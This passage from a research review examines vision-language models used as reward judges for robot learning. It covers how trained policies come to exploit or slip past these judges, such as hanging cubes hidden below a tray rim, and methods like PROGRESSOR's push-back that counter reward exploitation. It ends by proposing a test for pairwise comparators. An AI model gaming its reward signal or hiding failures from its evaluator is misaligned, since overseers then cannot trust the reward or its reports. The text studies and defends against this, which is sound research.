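A judge can also become less useful without being exploited. In another experiment, the program selected attempts by the simulator's true verdict, and the VLM's verdicts had no effect on training. Success reached 97.0%, compared with 66.8% without training. The share of all attempts in which the VLM accepted a cube still hanging in the gripper fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. But the VLM accepted 50.0% of the hanging cubes that remained, up from 31.1%, as more of them were now below the tray's rim, which hid the gap underneath from the camera. Fitting the settings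 to all attempts, good and bad, also raised this figure, to 41.4%, so part of the increase came from the way the program fitted the settings. A judge tested only on the initial policy's failures may therefore miss a larger share of the failures that remain after training.

One response is to update the reward model on the policy's own rollouts. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a small image network that predates most VLM progress models. The network takes the initial image, the current image and a goal image, and first learns to estimate progress from elapsed time in expert videos. The policy's reward is the estimated progress minus a penalty for uncertainty.

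During policy training, the program trains the network to rate frames from the policy's recent rollouts at 0.9 times their current estimate. The researchers call this step push-back. A frame rated 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, and if it keeps appearing, its target keeps falling. The program also continues training on the expert videos, which keeps the estimates for expert behaviour high. If a finished task appears equally often in both sources, and both have equal weight in training, its estimate m settles where m = (1 + 0.9m)/2, or about 0.91. The estimate for an image that appears only in the policy's rollouts falls towards 0.

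Push-back should make it harder for the policy to exploit a false peak in the reward for long. If the policy finds that the upper drawer earns a high reward, those images enter the next update and lose value, provided the network can tell the two drawers apart. But push-back lowers the estimate for unfamiliar behaviour, good or bad, so a new and better way of opening the middle drawer would lose reward too.

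Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR on six MetaWorld tasks. Push-back improved results considerably on harder tasks such as opening a door and hammering. On a simple reaching task, the policy learned quickly and then got worse, which the researchers attribute to push-back penalising behaviour already close to the expert's. They measured true reward and success but did not compare them with the predicted reward, so the gains may come from better guidance, less exploitation of the reward or both. Their real-robot experiments used recorded data and a frozen model.

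RL-VLM-F also updates its reward model during training, but it relies on the VLM's answers, whereas push-back assumes that the policy is worse than the expert. PrefVLM updates its similarity model partly by predicting the robot's actions. When Ghosh and colleagues left this step out, success rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to human preferences collected under an earlier, weaker policy. PrefVLM never shows a model two attempts side by side, so this result is weak evidence about a VLM that makes such comparisons.

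### The missing test for pairwise comparisons

A limited search of work up to November 2026 found no study like Luo and colleagues' that tests a pure pairwise comparator. Such a study would train a policy with a reward derived entirely from a VLM's judgments of which of two images or attempts is better. It would then report how the learned reward, true success and specific failures changed during training.

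Robometer was trained partly on comparisons, but Luo and colleagues never used its preference output. Their results show that training on comparisons does not make a reward model safe, but they don't show what happens when the comparisons themselves determine the reward.

In *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a VLM compares short stretches of the policy's own rollouts. A small network predicts which pairs the VLM will be able to tell apart, so that fewer queries end without an answer. The policy first trains on a reward written as code, then switches to one learned from the comparisons. Average success on six MetaWorld tasks was about 88%, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F. These results show that comparisons can help train a useful policy, but they don't show what the policy does when it fails.

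Two experiments described earlier each answer part of this question. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a true success reward protected the policy from deliberately wrong comparisons. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* found that the policy exploited the reward during training, but it tested only yes-or-no questions and left preference labels to future work.

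Researchers could start with Luo and colleagues' check, which takes few resources. They would take the initial policy's rollouts, have a VLM compare successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and fit utilities to its answers. If the wrong-object failures had a higher average utility than the rollouts they compete with, the rule would predict that training makes them more common. A full training run, with a control trained on the true reward, could then test that prediction.
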